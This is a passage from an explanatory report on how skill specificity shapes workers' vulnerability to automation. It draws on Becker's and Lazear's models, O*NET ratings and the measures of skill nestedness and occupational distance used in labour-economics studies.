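# Skill specificity and the vulnerability of occupations to automation

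## What makes a skill general or specific, and what makes a job vulnerable to automation?

Skill specificity is the degree to which a worker's skills are useful in only a few kinds of work. Reading comprehension is a general skill because almost every job requires it, while making dental crowns is a specific skill because very few jobs do. Economists have studied this difference since the early 1960s, mainly to explain wages, training and what happens to people who lose their jobs. It matters for automation because machines take over particular tasks, and the people who did those tasks then have to find another use for their skills.

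A worker's vulnerability to automation depends on how likely demand for the job is to fall and how much the worker would lose if it did. A specialised skill can raise one of these and lower the other, so judging whether specialists are more vulnerable requires considering both.

### From the firm to the occupation

The standard distinction between general and specific skills comes from the economist Gary Becker, who treated training as an investment. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, first published in 1962, called training general if it is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist who learned the trade in the army can use it in a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can work at another. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training has no effect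 on productivity elsewhere. An everyday example of specific training is learning how a particular organisation works. Most on-the-job training is a mixture, which Becker treated as the sum of a general and a specific part.

Whether training is general or specific affects who pays for it. Other firms will pay a worker the full value of general training, so the firm that provides it cannot recover its costs. The worker therefore pays for it by accepting a low wage while learning. With specific training, the firm loses its investment if the worker quits, and the worker loses out if the firm ends the job. Becker argued that the two sides therefore share the costs and the returns. The trained worker's output is then worth more than the wage, and the wage is higher than any other employer would offer.

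Suppose a specifically trained worker produces output worth 100, earns 85 and could earn 70 elsewhere. If the value of that output falls by a tenth, the firm still gains by keeping the worker, since 90 is more than 85. The same fall would leave a generally trained colleague, who produces 85 and earns 85, producing less than the wage. Becker concluded that firms are less likely to lay off workers with specific training when demand falls. But if the specifically trained worker does lose the job, the wage drops from 85 to 70, while the colleague can earn about 85 at another firm. Becker also noted that workers with specific training lose their jobs too if a permanent decline pushes the value of their output below their wage. A machine that permanently took over the same work at low cost would cause such a decline.

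Becker calls a skill general when many firms can use it, but automation often affects a whole occupation. By his account, well over 90 per cent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Their flying skill was general across firms, because any airline could use it, but specific to an occupation, because it was worth much less outside a cockpit. Pilots can apply to other airlines if their own fails, but not if automation leads all the airlines to cut the job at once.

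Economists moved away from treating skills as specific to a firm because they had trouble finding sizeable firm-specific skills. Edward Lazear, a labour economist at Stanford, complained that teachers fell back on examples such as "knowing how to find the restrooms". Yet in many wage studies, an extra year with the same firm had nearly as large an effect as an extra year of general work experience. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, pointed to earlier work by Kathryn Shaw in which experience in an occupation had about four times the effect of time with the firm. Gathmann and Schönberg (2006), in *How General Is Specific Human Capital?*, extended the idea to tasks, the pieces of work that make up a job. They found that skills are partly transferable across occupations and that people tend to move to occupations with similar task requirements. How much of a worker's skill carries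 over therefore depends on which occupation they move to.

### Lazear's skill-weights model

Lazear's own solution was to treat every skill as general and only the mix of skills a firm needs as specific. His example is a small Silicon Valley firm that sells software for tax optimisation. Its managers need some knowledge of tax law, economics and Java programming. Many other employers want each of these skills, but hardly any want all three in the same proportions. A manager who leaves may find a job that uses the tax law and economics but not the programming.

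The model has two skills, and a worker holds an amount A of the first and B of the second. Job i gives the first skill a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, and gives the second whatever weight remains. The worker's output there is

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

A specialist with A = 8 and B = 2 produces 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 in a job with λ = 0.9, but only 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 in a job with λ = 0.3. A balanced worker with A = B = 5 produces 5 in both. In Lazear's model, the loss from a move is the difference between the two jobs' weights times the difference between the worker's two skills, which for the specialist is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If either difference is zero, the worker loses nothing. Becker's firm-specific skill is an extreme case, with a positive weight in one firm and a weight of zero everywhere else.

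Eggenberger, Janssen and Backes-Gellner (2019), in *The value of specific skills in a globalized world*, moved the model from firms to occupations, on the ground that pay follows occupational skill bundles more closely than it follows the firm. A skill bundle is the set of skills an occupation requires, with the weight it gives to each. They also set out the wage equation from Lazear's later, 2009 version of the model. The current employer would pay up to the worker's output in the current job, and the best alternative employer would pay up to the worker's output there. Bargaining puts the wage halfway:

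wage = ½ × (output in the current job + output in the best outside job)

| | Specialist (A = 8, B = 2) | Balanced worker (A = B = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Output in current job (λ = 0.9) | 7.4 | 5 |
| Output in best outside job (λ = 0.3) | 3.8 | 5 |
| Wage in current job | 5.6 | 5 |
| Wage after losing it, if all other offers have λ = 0.3 | 3.8 | 5 |

The specialist earns more while the job lasts but loses about 32 per cent of the wage when it ends, whereas the balanced worker loses nothing. Eggenberger, Rinawi and Backes-Gellner (2018), in *Occupational specificity*, found a similar trade-off in practice, with more specific training bringing higher returns but less mobility between occupations.

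In Lazear's model, workers choose their skills before they know whether they will stay in the job. They build up the first skill until the cost of a little more of it equals its expected weight, which is an average of its weight in the current job and its weight in the market at large, balanced by the chance of staying, p. If the first skill's weight, λ, is 0.9 in the current job and averages 0.5 in the market, a worker with a 90 per cent chance of staying plans for a weight of 0.86, and one with a 30 per cent chance plans for 0.62. Secure workers therefore specialise more, and specialise further the longer they stay, so they have the most to lose if the job disappears unexpectedly.

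The number of other jobs on offer also matters. Suppose the weights in the market are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a single offer, the specialist can expect to produce 5 in the new job. Taking the best of two offers raises that to 6, and the best of five raises it to 7. The balanced worker produces 5 regardless. Eggenberger and colleagues applied this to foreign trade, where import competition reduces the number of offers and exports increase it. In their version of the model, a specialist loses more from an unexpected fall in offers and gains more from an unexpected rise.

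Automation could hurt a specialist more than a general shortage of job offers would, because it can remove exactly the jobs that suit the specialist. If a machine took over all work in which the first skill has a weight above 0.5, and the remaining jobs were spread evenly below that, the specialist's expected output from the best of five offers would fall from 7 to 4.5. The balanced worker would still produce 5. This example extends Lazear's arithmetic and assumes that nobody retrains, but it shows why the effects of a layoff at one firm are an imperfect guide to the effects of losing an occupation.

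The model also assumes that the values of a worker's skills add up, which is often wrong. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner (2023), in *IT skills, occupation specificity and job separations*, give the example of online research, which makes a worker's other skills more productive in almost any job. Two skills worth 10 and 15 separately might then be worth 35 together, where the original model would give 25. Programming a particular kind of machine tool does not have this effect, and is of little use to an employer who does not own that kind of tool.

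A skill is specific if few occupations require it. A bundle of skills is more specific the less the whole mix resembles what other jobs in the labour market need, so general skills can form a specific bundle, as they did for Lazear's software managers. Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner observe that marketing is probably combined with materials science much less often than with customer service. They class dental technicians as highly specific and logistics planners as less so.

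### Skills, tasks and the O*NET database

A skill is an ability that a worker uses to perform tasks. Interviewing a job applicant, for example, is a task that requires speaking, listening and some judgement. Most tasks draw on several skills, and one skill can be used in many tasks. Machines replace people at tasks, and they need not use the human skill to do so. A dishwasher cleans plates without manual dexterity. When a machine takes over a task, the worker's skill loses value only to the extent that it can't be used for other tasks.

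For the United States, the usual source on both is O*NET, a government database of occupations. It is organised around a "content model", a standard list of the kinds of information that describe work (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025, *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate Labor Market Data*). As of the August 2026 release, it had data from workers and occupational experts for 912 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). It has separate files for skills, knowledge, abilities and tasks. In one round of analysis that O*NET documents, eight occupational analysts rated each of the 35 skills for every occupation they assessed.

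The analysts rate a skill's importance from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("extremely important") and its level, the degree of the skill that the job needs, from 0 to 7. Both ratings can be converted to a scale of 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the range and multiplying by 100, so an importance of 3 becomes 50 and a level of 5 becomes 71. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* explains the difference between importance and level with lawyers and paralegals. Speaking is important in both occupations, but lawyers need a converted level of 70 and paralegals a level of 54. On the same scale, greeting tourists is placed at 28 and arguing a case before the Supreme Court at 85. These reference points differ from skill to skill, so a level of 70 in speaking is not the same achievement as a level of 70 in mathematics.

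A set of these ratings is the closest match in the data to Lazear's weights. In sample figures from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), farm equipment mechanics have importance ratings of 3.00 for reading comprehension, 3.12 for speaking and 2.00 for negotiation. Even a job that most people would call specialised relies on general skills, so "specialised" describes the proportions in which a job combines skills.

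O*NET rates tasks on their own scales, using workers' reports of whether a task is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. It counts a task as core if at least 67 per cent of workers find it relevant and its average importance is 3.0 or more. Researchers who study what a technology can do often start from tasks, while those who study specificity often start from skills, which is one reason their results can be hard to compare.

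The database has some weaknesses for this purpose. Its ratings are averages for each occupation, so they don't show how people in the same occupation differ. Each release updates only some of the ratings, so the data mix older and newer figures. The August 2026 release, for example, updated skills for 157 occupations. The 35 skills are also broad. Programming is a single entry, whatever the language, and a finer list would make many skills look rarer. Since May 2026, O*NET has divided its skills into "Essential Skills" and "Transferable Skills", but the "Transferable" label does not show that a skill would keep its value in another job. That group includes programming and repairing, which relatively few occupations need at a high level.

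### Exposure, displacement and loss

Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do, or help to do, an occupation's tasks. Displacement is the loss of a job because demand for it has fallen. Exposure does not always lead to displacement, since a firm may decide against the technology, use it to help its staff, or find that cheaper output brings in more customers and more work. Researchers need employment records to find out whether it has. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who combined exposure scores with payroll data and found that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations.

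Adjustment cost is the earnings and employment that a displaced worker loses in moving to other work, including lower pay in the next job and the months without one. It depends partly on transferability, the share of a worker's skill that keeps its value in another occupation. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) builds an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 per cent of the American workforce. The index combines savings, age, the density of the local labour market and the transferability of skills, according to Brookings' *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

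Manning and Aguirre's results show why exposure alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million people, concentrated in clerical and administrative work, combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt. Manning and Aguirre stress that exposure reflects possible changes to tasks, "not inevitable displacement". An index of adaptive capacity measures people's means of coping with job loss, but doesn't estimate what they would lose.

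Vulnerability, as used here, combines the two risks:

vulnerability = chance of displacement × loss if displaced

If a specialist has a 10 per cent chance of displacement and would lose 40 per cent of earnings on losing the job, the expected loss is 4 per cent. For a generalist with a 30 per cent chance of displacement and a 10 per cent loss, it is 3 per cent. The specialist is a third as likely to lose the job but is still more vulnerable. The order reverses if the specialist's chance of displacement falls below 7.5 per cent. Evidence that machines take over general skills first would therefore not be enough to show which worker is worse off, nor would evidence that specialists lose more when displaced.

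An average also doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread. A 4 per cent expected loss means that nine specialists in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 40 per cent of their earnings. Most people would find that risk worse than a certain cut of 4 per cent, and few can insure against it.

The formula leaves out workers who keep their jobs but earn less. In Lazear's wage equation, pay depends partly on the best outside offer. If the specialist in the example could move to a job with λ = 0.7, where output would be 6.2, the current wage would be 6.8. If automation removes that outside job and leaves only the one with λ = 0.3, the wage falls to 5.6, a cut of almost 18 per cent. The specialist would not be counted as displaced, having kept the same job and produced as much as before.

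## How is the specificity of skills measured?

The weights in Lazear's model are hard to find for real jobs, so researchers instead estimate specificity from three kinds of data: how many occupations need a skill, how closely an occupation's skill bundle resembles those of other jobs, and which jobs workers move between. The first gives a score for a single skill, and the other two give scores for occupations. An occupation can look specialised on one measure but not on another, so any finding about how automation affects "specialists" depends on how the researchers identified them.

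### Counting the occupations that need a skill

The most direct approach is to see how many occupations require a skill, and at what level. Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025) did this for 968 American occupations in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, using the 2019 edition of O*NET. They took 120 items from the database's lists of skills, knowledge and abilities and called them all skills, so their list includes stamina and night vision as well as programming and biology.

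Hosseinioun and colleagues looked at how many occupations require each skill at each level from 0 to 7. Most occupations need oral expression at a level of 3 or 4, so its graph peaks in the middle. Most need little or no programming while a few need a lot, so the graph for programming peaks near zero and has a long tail. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the skills into three groups by the shape of their graphs.

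| Group | Items | Median required level | Examples, with the number of occupations in which the skill stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31 | 3.34 | Oral comprehension (682), writing (514) |
| Intermediate | 43 | 2.37 | Negotiation (277), number facility (264) |
| Specific | 46 | 0.87 | Repairing (91), programming (29) |

The examples come from the supplement to *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*. Number facility is O*NET's term for doing arithmetic quickly and correctly. The average required level in the specific group is 1.22, well above the median, because a few occupations need these skills at a high level.

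Three standard statistical tests gave different numbers of groups (two, three and four), and Hosseinioun and colleagues chose three. They report that the ranking of skills from general to specific is the same with two, three or four groups. Using the importance of a skill instead of its level also makes little difference, since the two ratings have a correlation of 0.94.

Grouping skills by the shape of the graph can give different results from counting the occupations in which they stand out. Mechanical knowledge is in the specific group even though it stands out in 354 occupations, while hearing sensitivity is in the intermediate group and stands out in only 85. This is probably because most jobs need ordinary hearing and few need exceptional hearing, whereas many jobs need almost no mechanical knowledge. The results also depend on O*NET's categories, which include mathematics both as a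 field of knowledge, which is general, and as a skill, which is intermediate.

The specific group is also mixed. Nineteen of its 46 items come from O*NET's list of abilities, nearly all of them physical or sensory, such as stamina, reaction time and peripheral vision. The other 27 include medicine, programming and repairing. A technology that automated programming would have no obvious effect on the value of good night vision, so an average for the whole group can hide large differences in what machines can do.

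A made-up labour market with three occupations shows how much the definition of "needing" a skill matters. The number under each skill is the level the occupation requires.

| | Writing | Arithmetic | Machine repair | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 4 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Teacher | 5 | 2 | 0 | 30% |
| Mechanic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20% |

All three occupations need some arithmetic, so arithmetic is completely general if any amount counts. If only a level of 3 or more counts, just one occupation needs it, which makes it as rare as machine repair. But that occupation employs half of all workers, while mechanics make up only a fifth. Counting occupations ignores this difference because it gives an occupation with two thousand workers the same weight as one with two million.

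### Local reaching centrality

Hosseinioun and colleagues also measured generality with a network that shows which skills tend to depend on others. They expected to find sequences in the skills that jobs require, similar to the way students learn algebra before calculus.

To build the network, Hosseinioun and colleagues first reduced each rating to a yes or a no, according to whether the skill stands out in the occupation. Then, for each pair of skills, they calculated how often an occupation that needs one also needs the other. The skill of mathematics stands out in 284 occupations and programming in 29. If all 29 programming occupations also needed mathematics, the chance that a programming occupation needs mathematics would be 100 per cent, but the chance that a mathematical occupation needs programming would be only about 10 per cent. In such a case, they drew an arrow from mathematics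 to programming. They left out pairs of skills that do not occur together clearly more often than chance would predict, and pairs for which the two probabilities are too similar. The network has 115 skills and 1,796 arrows.

A skill's local reaching centrality is the share of the other skills that can be reached from it by following the arrows. If arrows run from deductive reasoning to mathematics and from mathematics to programming, deductive reasoning reaches both other skills, mathematics reaches one and programming reaches none. A skill that reaches more of the others is more general.

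This measure has a correlation of about 0.71 with a skill's median required level, which Hosseinioun and colleagues present as a sign that their measures agree. But the agreement is partly built into the method. For each pair of skills, one probability divides the number of occupations that need both skills by the number that need the first, and the other divides it by the number that need the second. Dividing by the smaller number always gives the larger probability, so any arrow between two skills must run from the more widespread one to the rarer one, whatever order people learn them in.

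The network adds information about which skills go together. Programming is nested, meaning it is a specific skill that usually comes with the general skills it builds on. Repairing is unnested, because jobs that need it do not depend on general skills in the same way. A count of occupations would classify both simply as specific.

The arrows between skills are weaker evidence about how people learn. An occupation might require two skills together because one is a prerequisite for the other, or because firms give both kinds of work to senior staff. Hosseinioun and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing management jobs and social skills, and their results held. In the preprint *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems*, Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their data show what jobs require but not when workers acquired the skills. They assume that people seldom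 learn a skill long before a job calls for it. A clerk who programs well at home counts as having only a clerk's skills, though the programming could matter a great deal if the clerk were laid off.

### Measuring the distance between skill bundles

Common skills can form a specific bundle, as they did for Lazear's software managers, so some economists compare whole bundles. An early attempt began with the fact that firms in German-speaking countries invest heavily in training apprentices, which Becker's theory cannot explain if the skills are general. In *Specificity of occupational training and occupational mobility*, Geel, Mure and Backes-Gellner (2011) asked whether the training was general, and used Lazear's approach to estimate the weight of each skill in each occupation.

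In *Occupational specificity*, Eggenberger and colleagues took the skill bundles from training curricula and linked them to the demands of the labour market. In their later study of foreign trade, Eggenberger and colleagues applied the same idea to Germany, using BERUFENET, a database that the German Federal Employment Agency maintains for career guidance and job placement. Its experts use training guidelines, job applications and job offers to give each occupation a list of core skills. The database has about 8,000 different skill items and 3,900 occupations, which the researchers combined into 422 groups. They then calculated the distance between every pair of groups and averaged the distances, giving more weight to occupations with more jobs:

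specificity of occupation o = Σ (distance from o to p) × (employment in p ÷ total employment)

The sum runs over all occupations p. A high score means that the typical job in the labour market needs a very different bundle.

Eggenberger and colleagues measure the distance between two skill bundles as the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the number of core skills that appear on only one of the two lists. Tool mechanics have nine core skills and share four of them with precision mechanics and one with construction carpenters. If the other two occupations also have nine core skills each, tool mechanics are at a distance of √10, or about 3.2, from precision mechanics and √16, or 4, from carpenters.

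For ratings like those in O*NET, a common alternative is cosine similarity. It compares the proportions of two bundles and runs from 0, when they have nothing in common, to 1, when their proportions are identical. To calculate it, multiply the two occupations' ratings skill by skill, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two bundles' lengths. A bundle's length is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 5 for the clerk and 5.39 for the teacher. Their similarity is

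(4 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5.39) = 0.97

The same calculation gives a similarity of 0.37 for the clerk and the mechanic and 0.31 for the teacher and the mechanic. Subtracting each similarity from 1 turns it into a distance.

| | Distance to clerk | Distance to teacher | Distance to mechanic | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | – | 0.034 | 0.635 | 0.27 |
| Teacher | 0.034 | – | 0.695 | 0.22 |
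| Mechanic | 0.635 | 0.695 | – | 0.66 |

Of every 50 jobs outside clerical work, 30 are in teaching and 20 in repair. The clerk's specificity is therefore (30 × 0.034 + 20 × 0.635) ÷ 50, or about 0.27. For the mechanic, it is (50 × 0.635 + 30 × 0.695) ÷ 80, or about 0.66. The mechanic's bundle is more than twice as specific as the clerk's, even though mechanics need all three skills and clerks need only two.

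These figures leave out jobs in the worker's own occupation. Eggenberger and colleagues include them at a distance of zero, which would lower the clerk's score to 0.14 and the mechanic's to 0.53. Including them makes sense when one firm lays off workers, but less sense when automation affects the whole occupation. A published specificity score may therefore make workers in large occupations look safer from automation than they are.

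The score also depends on the rest of the labour market. If clerks and mechanics swapped their shares of employment, the clerk's specificity would rise from 0.27 to 0.41, even though clerks' skills had not changed. With each worker's own occupation included in the calculation, the clerk and the mechanic would score almost the same, at 0.33 and 0.34. An occupation's size alone doesn't determine its specificity. In the German data, pharmacists are a very small occupation with a fairly general skill bundle, and building construction workers are a large one with a specific bundle. Sales staff score about one standard deviation below the average for specificity, and medical-technical assistants about one above it.

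The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can also matter. A junior clerk who needs half as much of each skill as the ordinary clerk would have ratings of 2, 1.5 and 0. The cosine distance between the two jobs is zero because the proportions are the same, but the Euclidean distance is 2.5. Cosine similarity is closer to Lazear's idea that jobs differ in the weights they give to skills, but it would also imply that the junior clerk could move straight into the ordinary clerk's job. Euclidean distance accounts for the gap in level. But both measures are the same in either direction, so moving from paralegal to lawyer counts as the same distance as moving from lawyer to paralegal.

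### When common skills make a specific bundle

Suppose the made-up labour market also has some auditors, too few to affect the employment shares, who need arithmetic at a level of 5, writing at a level of 1 and no machine repair. Every other occupation needs some arithmetic and writing, so auditors are pure generalists by a count of skills. But their bundle has a specificity of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for clerks and 0.22 for teachers, because no other job relies so heavily on arithmetic.

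If a machine took over most arithmetic, the auditors would lose most of their work and be left with a little writing, while the clerks would lose part of their work and keep their main skill. Sorting workers by whether they had any rare skills would put auditors and clerks in the same group and hide this difference.

It is also unreliable to assume that practical training is specific and classroom learning is general. Backes-Gellner and Eggenberger found that Swiss apprentices learn some widely used skills at work, such as sales techniques, which transfer well between jobs. The apprentices also learn some rare skills at school, such as the law on construction planning.

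An average distance can mislead, because a worker needs only one good job. Suppose one worker's skills are half useful everywhere, at a distance of 0.5 from every job, while another's fit half of all jobs perfectly and are useless in the rest. Both have an average distance of 0.5. But with five random job offers, the second worker has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect fit, and the first has no chance. Lazear's model is about the best outside offer, so the distance to the nearest few occupations may be a better guide to a worker's prospects than the average distance to all of them.

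A short distance to other jobs helps a worker only if those jobs still exist. The clerk in the example has a low specificity score mainly because teaching requires a very similar mix of skills. If a technology that could write reduced demand for both clerks and teachers, the clerk's only alternative would be repair work, at a distance of 0.635. This could happen without any change in the skills the occupations require or in the clerk's abilities. Specificity scores calculated before a technology arrives don't account for such joint losses.

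### Broad and narrow lists of skills

O*NET's broad categories make jobs look more alike than they are, and so make skills look more transferable. A surgeon and a dentist, for example, can have similar ratings for "Medicine and Dentistry" although neither could do the other's job.

A list as long as BERUFENET's can instead make occupations look more different than they are. If it has separate entries for two similar ways of joining metal, two occupations that use one each will appear to share no skills, even if a worker could switch after a week of practice. A simple comparison of lists counts the two methods as being as different as welding and bookkeeping. Researchers can reduce the problem by grouping related skills, but they then have to decide which skills are related.

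Eggenberger and Backes-Gellner used machine-learning tools to build a list of skills from the wording of Swiss apprenticeship curricula and to match each passage in a curriculum to a skill on the list. This also let them estimate how important each skill is in the training. Swiss curricula are suitable because they describe in detail what apprentices learn over three or four years, and about two-thirds of young people in Switzerland do an apprenticeship.

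Curricula reflect what workers have learned more closely than O*NET's ratings of what jobs require, but they go out of date. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) examines five decades of German training curricula and finds that technological change leads to updates that put more emphasis on digital and social skills. Two workers with the same qualification may therefore have trained in different bundles of skills if one is 25 and the other 55. Learning on the job widens the difference. A measure based on the current curriculum describes the younger worker better, although the older one may have more to lose from automation.

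### Inferring transferability from workers' moves

Researchers also measure specificity by tracking where workers go when they change jobs. If many people move from one occupation to another, employers in the second probably value what they learned in the first. This method can pick up skills that no database lists, such as knowing an industry's customers.

Raw numbers of moves are misleading because large occupations attract more people. Researchers therefore compare the moves they observe with the number they would expect if people chose their next job at random:

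expected moves from i to j = (all moves out of i × all moves into j) ÷ all moves

Suppose 1,000 people change occupation in a year. If 400 of them leave clerical work and 200 enter teaching, chance alone would lead about 80 clerks to become teachers. If 120 do, the ratio of observed to expected moves is 1.5, which suggests that the skills transfer well. If 150 people enter repair work, the expected number of former clerks among them is 60, so if only 6 make the move, the ratio is 0.1. By this measure, an occupation has specific skills if its workers have high ratios with few large occupations.

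The ratio can depend on the direction of a move, whereas the distance between two bundles is the same both ways. Hosseinioun and colleagues studied registered nurses who became nurse practitioners, a better-paid job with the authority to prescribe medicine. Nurses who make this move add to both their general and specific skills. Many nurses have reason to make it, but few nurse practitioners have reason to go back, so the ratios for the two directions would differ.

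Moves between occupations seem to reflect skills, since Gathmann and Schönberg found that people tend to choose occupations with similar tasks. Hosseinioun and colleagues studied 20 million American résumés from 2007 to 2020, which record more than 70 million job transitions. Over the first five moves of a career, people tended to go to jobs that required more general skills and more nested skills. When the researchers shuffled the order of each person's jobs, the pattern disappeared. They used the résumés to check their network of skills, not to calculate a transferability score, but the result suggests that the skills in O*NET are related to the career paths people take.

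The résumé data are also messy. Some janitors and models appeared to have become chief executives in a single step, sometimes with overlapping dates. For their main analysis, Hosseinioun and colleagues removed jobs that lasted less than a year and moves within the same occupation. The résumés also overrepresent people in jobs that need nested skills, so they are a weaker guide to manual work. Finally, there are few observations for each kind of move, because 422 occupations allow almost 178,000 possible moves from one to another. Even a million job changes would give an average of fewer than six for each.

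### What else keeps workers in or out of a job

Pay is the most obvious reason why moves between occupations are an imperfect guide to skills. A surgeon could do much of a nurse's work, but few surgeons become nurses, because they would earn far less. A measure based on moves would therefore understate the value of surgical skills in nursing. Workers in a well-paid occupation may seldom leave it because they don't want to, which can make their skills look more specific than they are. If automation eliminated their jobs, they would consider moves they had never made.

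Working hours affect people's choices too. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that women tend to work in jobs that require fewer nested skills than men's jobs, but the gap shrank by more than a third after accounting for irregular hours and overtime. Some people, including some who could do the work, therefore seem to avoid certain jobs because of the schedule. Hosseinioun and colleagues also found large shortfalls in the nested skills that depend on English among Hispanic workers, especially recent arrivals in the United States. These workers might have moved into quite different jobs with better English, so their job histories understate how far their other skills could take them.

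Two occupations may need nearly the same skills, but licensing law may bar a worker in one from practising the other without years of further study. A comparison of skill bundles would then make the move look easier than it is. A measure based on how often workers move between occupations would reflect the barrier correctly but make it look like a lack of skill. The effect on a worker who has just lost a job is much the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal to a government that wants to help, because retraining can fix a lack of skill but may do little about a licensing rule.

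Measuring an occupation's specificity by how rarely its workers leave also risks circular reasoning, because the measure can't then explain why they rarely leave. Measures based on curricula or skill ratings avoid this, because researchers can calculate them first and check them against what workers do afterwards. Eggenberger and colleagues used such a measure to test whether people with more specific training changed occupation less often.

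Comparing data on skills with data on job moves can help to separate differences in skills from other barriers to moving. If two occupations have similar bundles of skills but few people move between them, the cause may be pay, licensing, location or a skill missing from the list. If many people move between occupations with very different bundles, the list may have left out something that employers value, or the new job may need so little training that almost anyone can do it. In that last case, frequent moves would be a poor sign that skills transfer, because the workers would no longer be using most of theirs.

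## Before language models, were specialised skills easier to automate?

Before language models, specialised skills as a whole were not clearly easier to automate than general ones. Forecasters considered most scientific and technical specialities fairly safe from computers and robots, and many manual and mechanical specialities less safe. The evidence comes mainly from forecasts made in the 2010s, which are now dated because language models have become good at some tasks that forecasters expected to be hard for machines, such as persuasion.

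### The case that narrow work is easier to automate

Dividing a craft into small steps makes each step easier for a machine to perform. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, give the example of the assembly line, which turned the varied work of an artisan's shop into repetitive tasks for unskilled workers. A machine that repeats one movement under fixed conditions does not need an artisan's ability to adapt. Builders similarly make parts of a house in a factory, where robots do not have to cope with bad weather or an irregular site. Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on the floor to give its robots their exact location.

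*Small cities face greater impact from automation* (Frank, Sun and colleagues, 2017) raises the same possibility for cities. Large cities have a finer division of labour, which could separate out the routine tasks and put more of their workers at risk. This fits how economists understood computers at the time. In a model that David Autor and colleagues published in 2003, computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and make people more productive in many non-routine tasks.

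A narrow job does not necessarily require a specific skill. A worker who fits the same part to every car that passes has a very narrow job, which most people could learn quickly. Artisans who made the whole product had a rare skill and used it in a varied job. The assembly line reduced the value of that skill without any machine copying it, because the factory no longer needed anyone who could do that. Specialists can therefore lose their work to a reorganisation that makes their skill unnecessary, even if the skill is very hard to automate.

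### Why much specialised work looked safe

Frey and Osborne thought that machine learning had extended automation well beyond routine tasks. They argued that, with enough data, a machine could do almost anything that did not require handling irregular objects in untidy surroundings, coming up with ideas that are both new and valuable, or dealing with people. They expected these three "engineering bottlenecks" to last for another decade or two.

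On this view, a skill's rarity matters less than whether it involves a bottleneck to automation. Frey and Osborne concluded that the safest jobs were generalist jobs that depend on understanding people, such as chief executive, and specialist jobs that produce new ideas, such as mathematician. They put paralegals in the high-risk group and lawyers in the low-risk group, although both need specialised legal knowledge. Computers could already search documents for a case, but they could not negotiate a settlement or devise a new line of argument.

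Cost can also protect rare skills. Suppose a machine costs $50 million to develop and saves $10,000 a year for each worker it replaces. The savings would cover the development cost in five years in an occupation with 1,000 workers, but in less than three weeks in one with 100,000. A small occupation may therefore escape automation for a long time even if its work is technically easy to automate. The protection is weaker against a machine that can do many kinds of work, because its developer can spread the cost over all of them. Frey and Osborne's example is Baxter, a $22,000 robot that a worker could train by guiding its arms through the necessary movements instead of programming it.

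### The nestedness score

Hosseinioun and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how specific skills differ. In their network of skills, arrows run from common skills to the rarer ones that seem to depend on them. They calculated the probability of reaching a particular skill by following these arrows at random. Many paths from general skills lead to programming and negotiation, but few lead to repairing.

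To turn this into a score, they borrowed a measure from ecology. Ecologists call a community of plants and insects nested if less choosy insects also visit the plants that choosy ones visit. Similarly, skills are perfectly nested if every occupation that needs a rare skill also needs the more common ones.

Counting clashes is one way to measure departures from perfect nesting. Two occupations clash over a pair of skills if each needs a skill in the pair that the other does not. Suppose four of six occupations need writing. Two of those four also need programming, and only the other two occupations need repairing. Writing and programming produce no clashes, because every occupation that needs programming also needs writing. Writing and repairing produce eight, because each of the four writing occupations clashes with each of the two repair occupations.

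These counts mean little without a comparison, because the number of clashes also depends on how common each skill is. Hosseinioun and colleagues therefore took one skill at a time and reassigned it to occupations at random, keeping the number of occupations that needed it the same. They did this 5,000 times for each skill and calculated

nestedness score = (actual nestedness − average nestedness after reassignment) ÷ standard deviation after reassignment

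In the example, a skill assigned at random to two of the six occupations would average 2.13 clashes with writing, with a standard deviation of about 2.13. Fewer clashes mean more nesting, so programming scores (2.13 − 0) ÷ 2.13, or +1.0, and repairing scores (2.13 − 8) ÷ 2.13, or −2.8. The two skills are equally rare, and their scores differ only because they occur alongside different skills. In the real data, the calculation covers all the skills and occupations at once.

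A specific skill counts as nested if its score is positive and unnested if its score is negative. Of the 46 specific skills, 18 are nested, including programming, medicine, physics, fine arts and foreign languages. The other 28 are unnested, including repairing, installation, food production, stamina and night vision.

All 19 of the specific items from O*NET's list of abilities are in the unnested group. The other nine unnested items are practical, such as equipment maintenance and troubleshooting. The score uses no information about what a skill involves, but it separates academic and professional specialities from physical and mechanical ones. The boundary is fairly stable. When Hosseinioun and colleagues instead classified skills by how closely they correlate with general skills, only two of the 46, food production and knowledge of building and construction, changed groups, both becoming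 nested.

### What nested and unnested skills are worth

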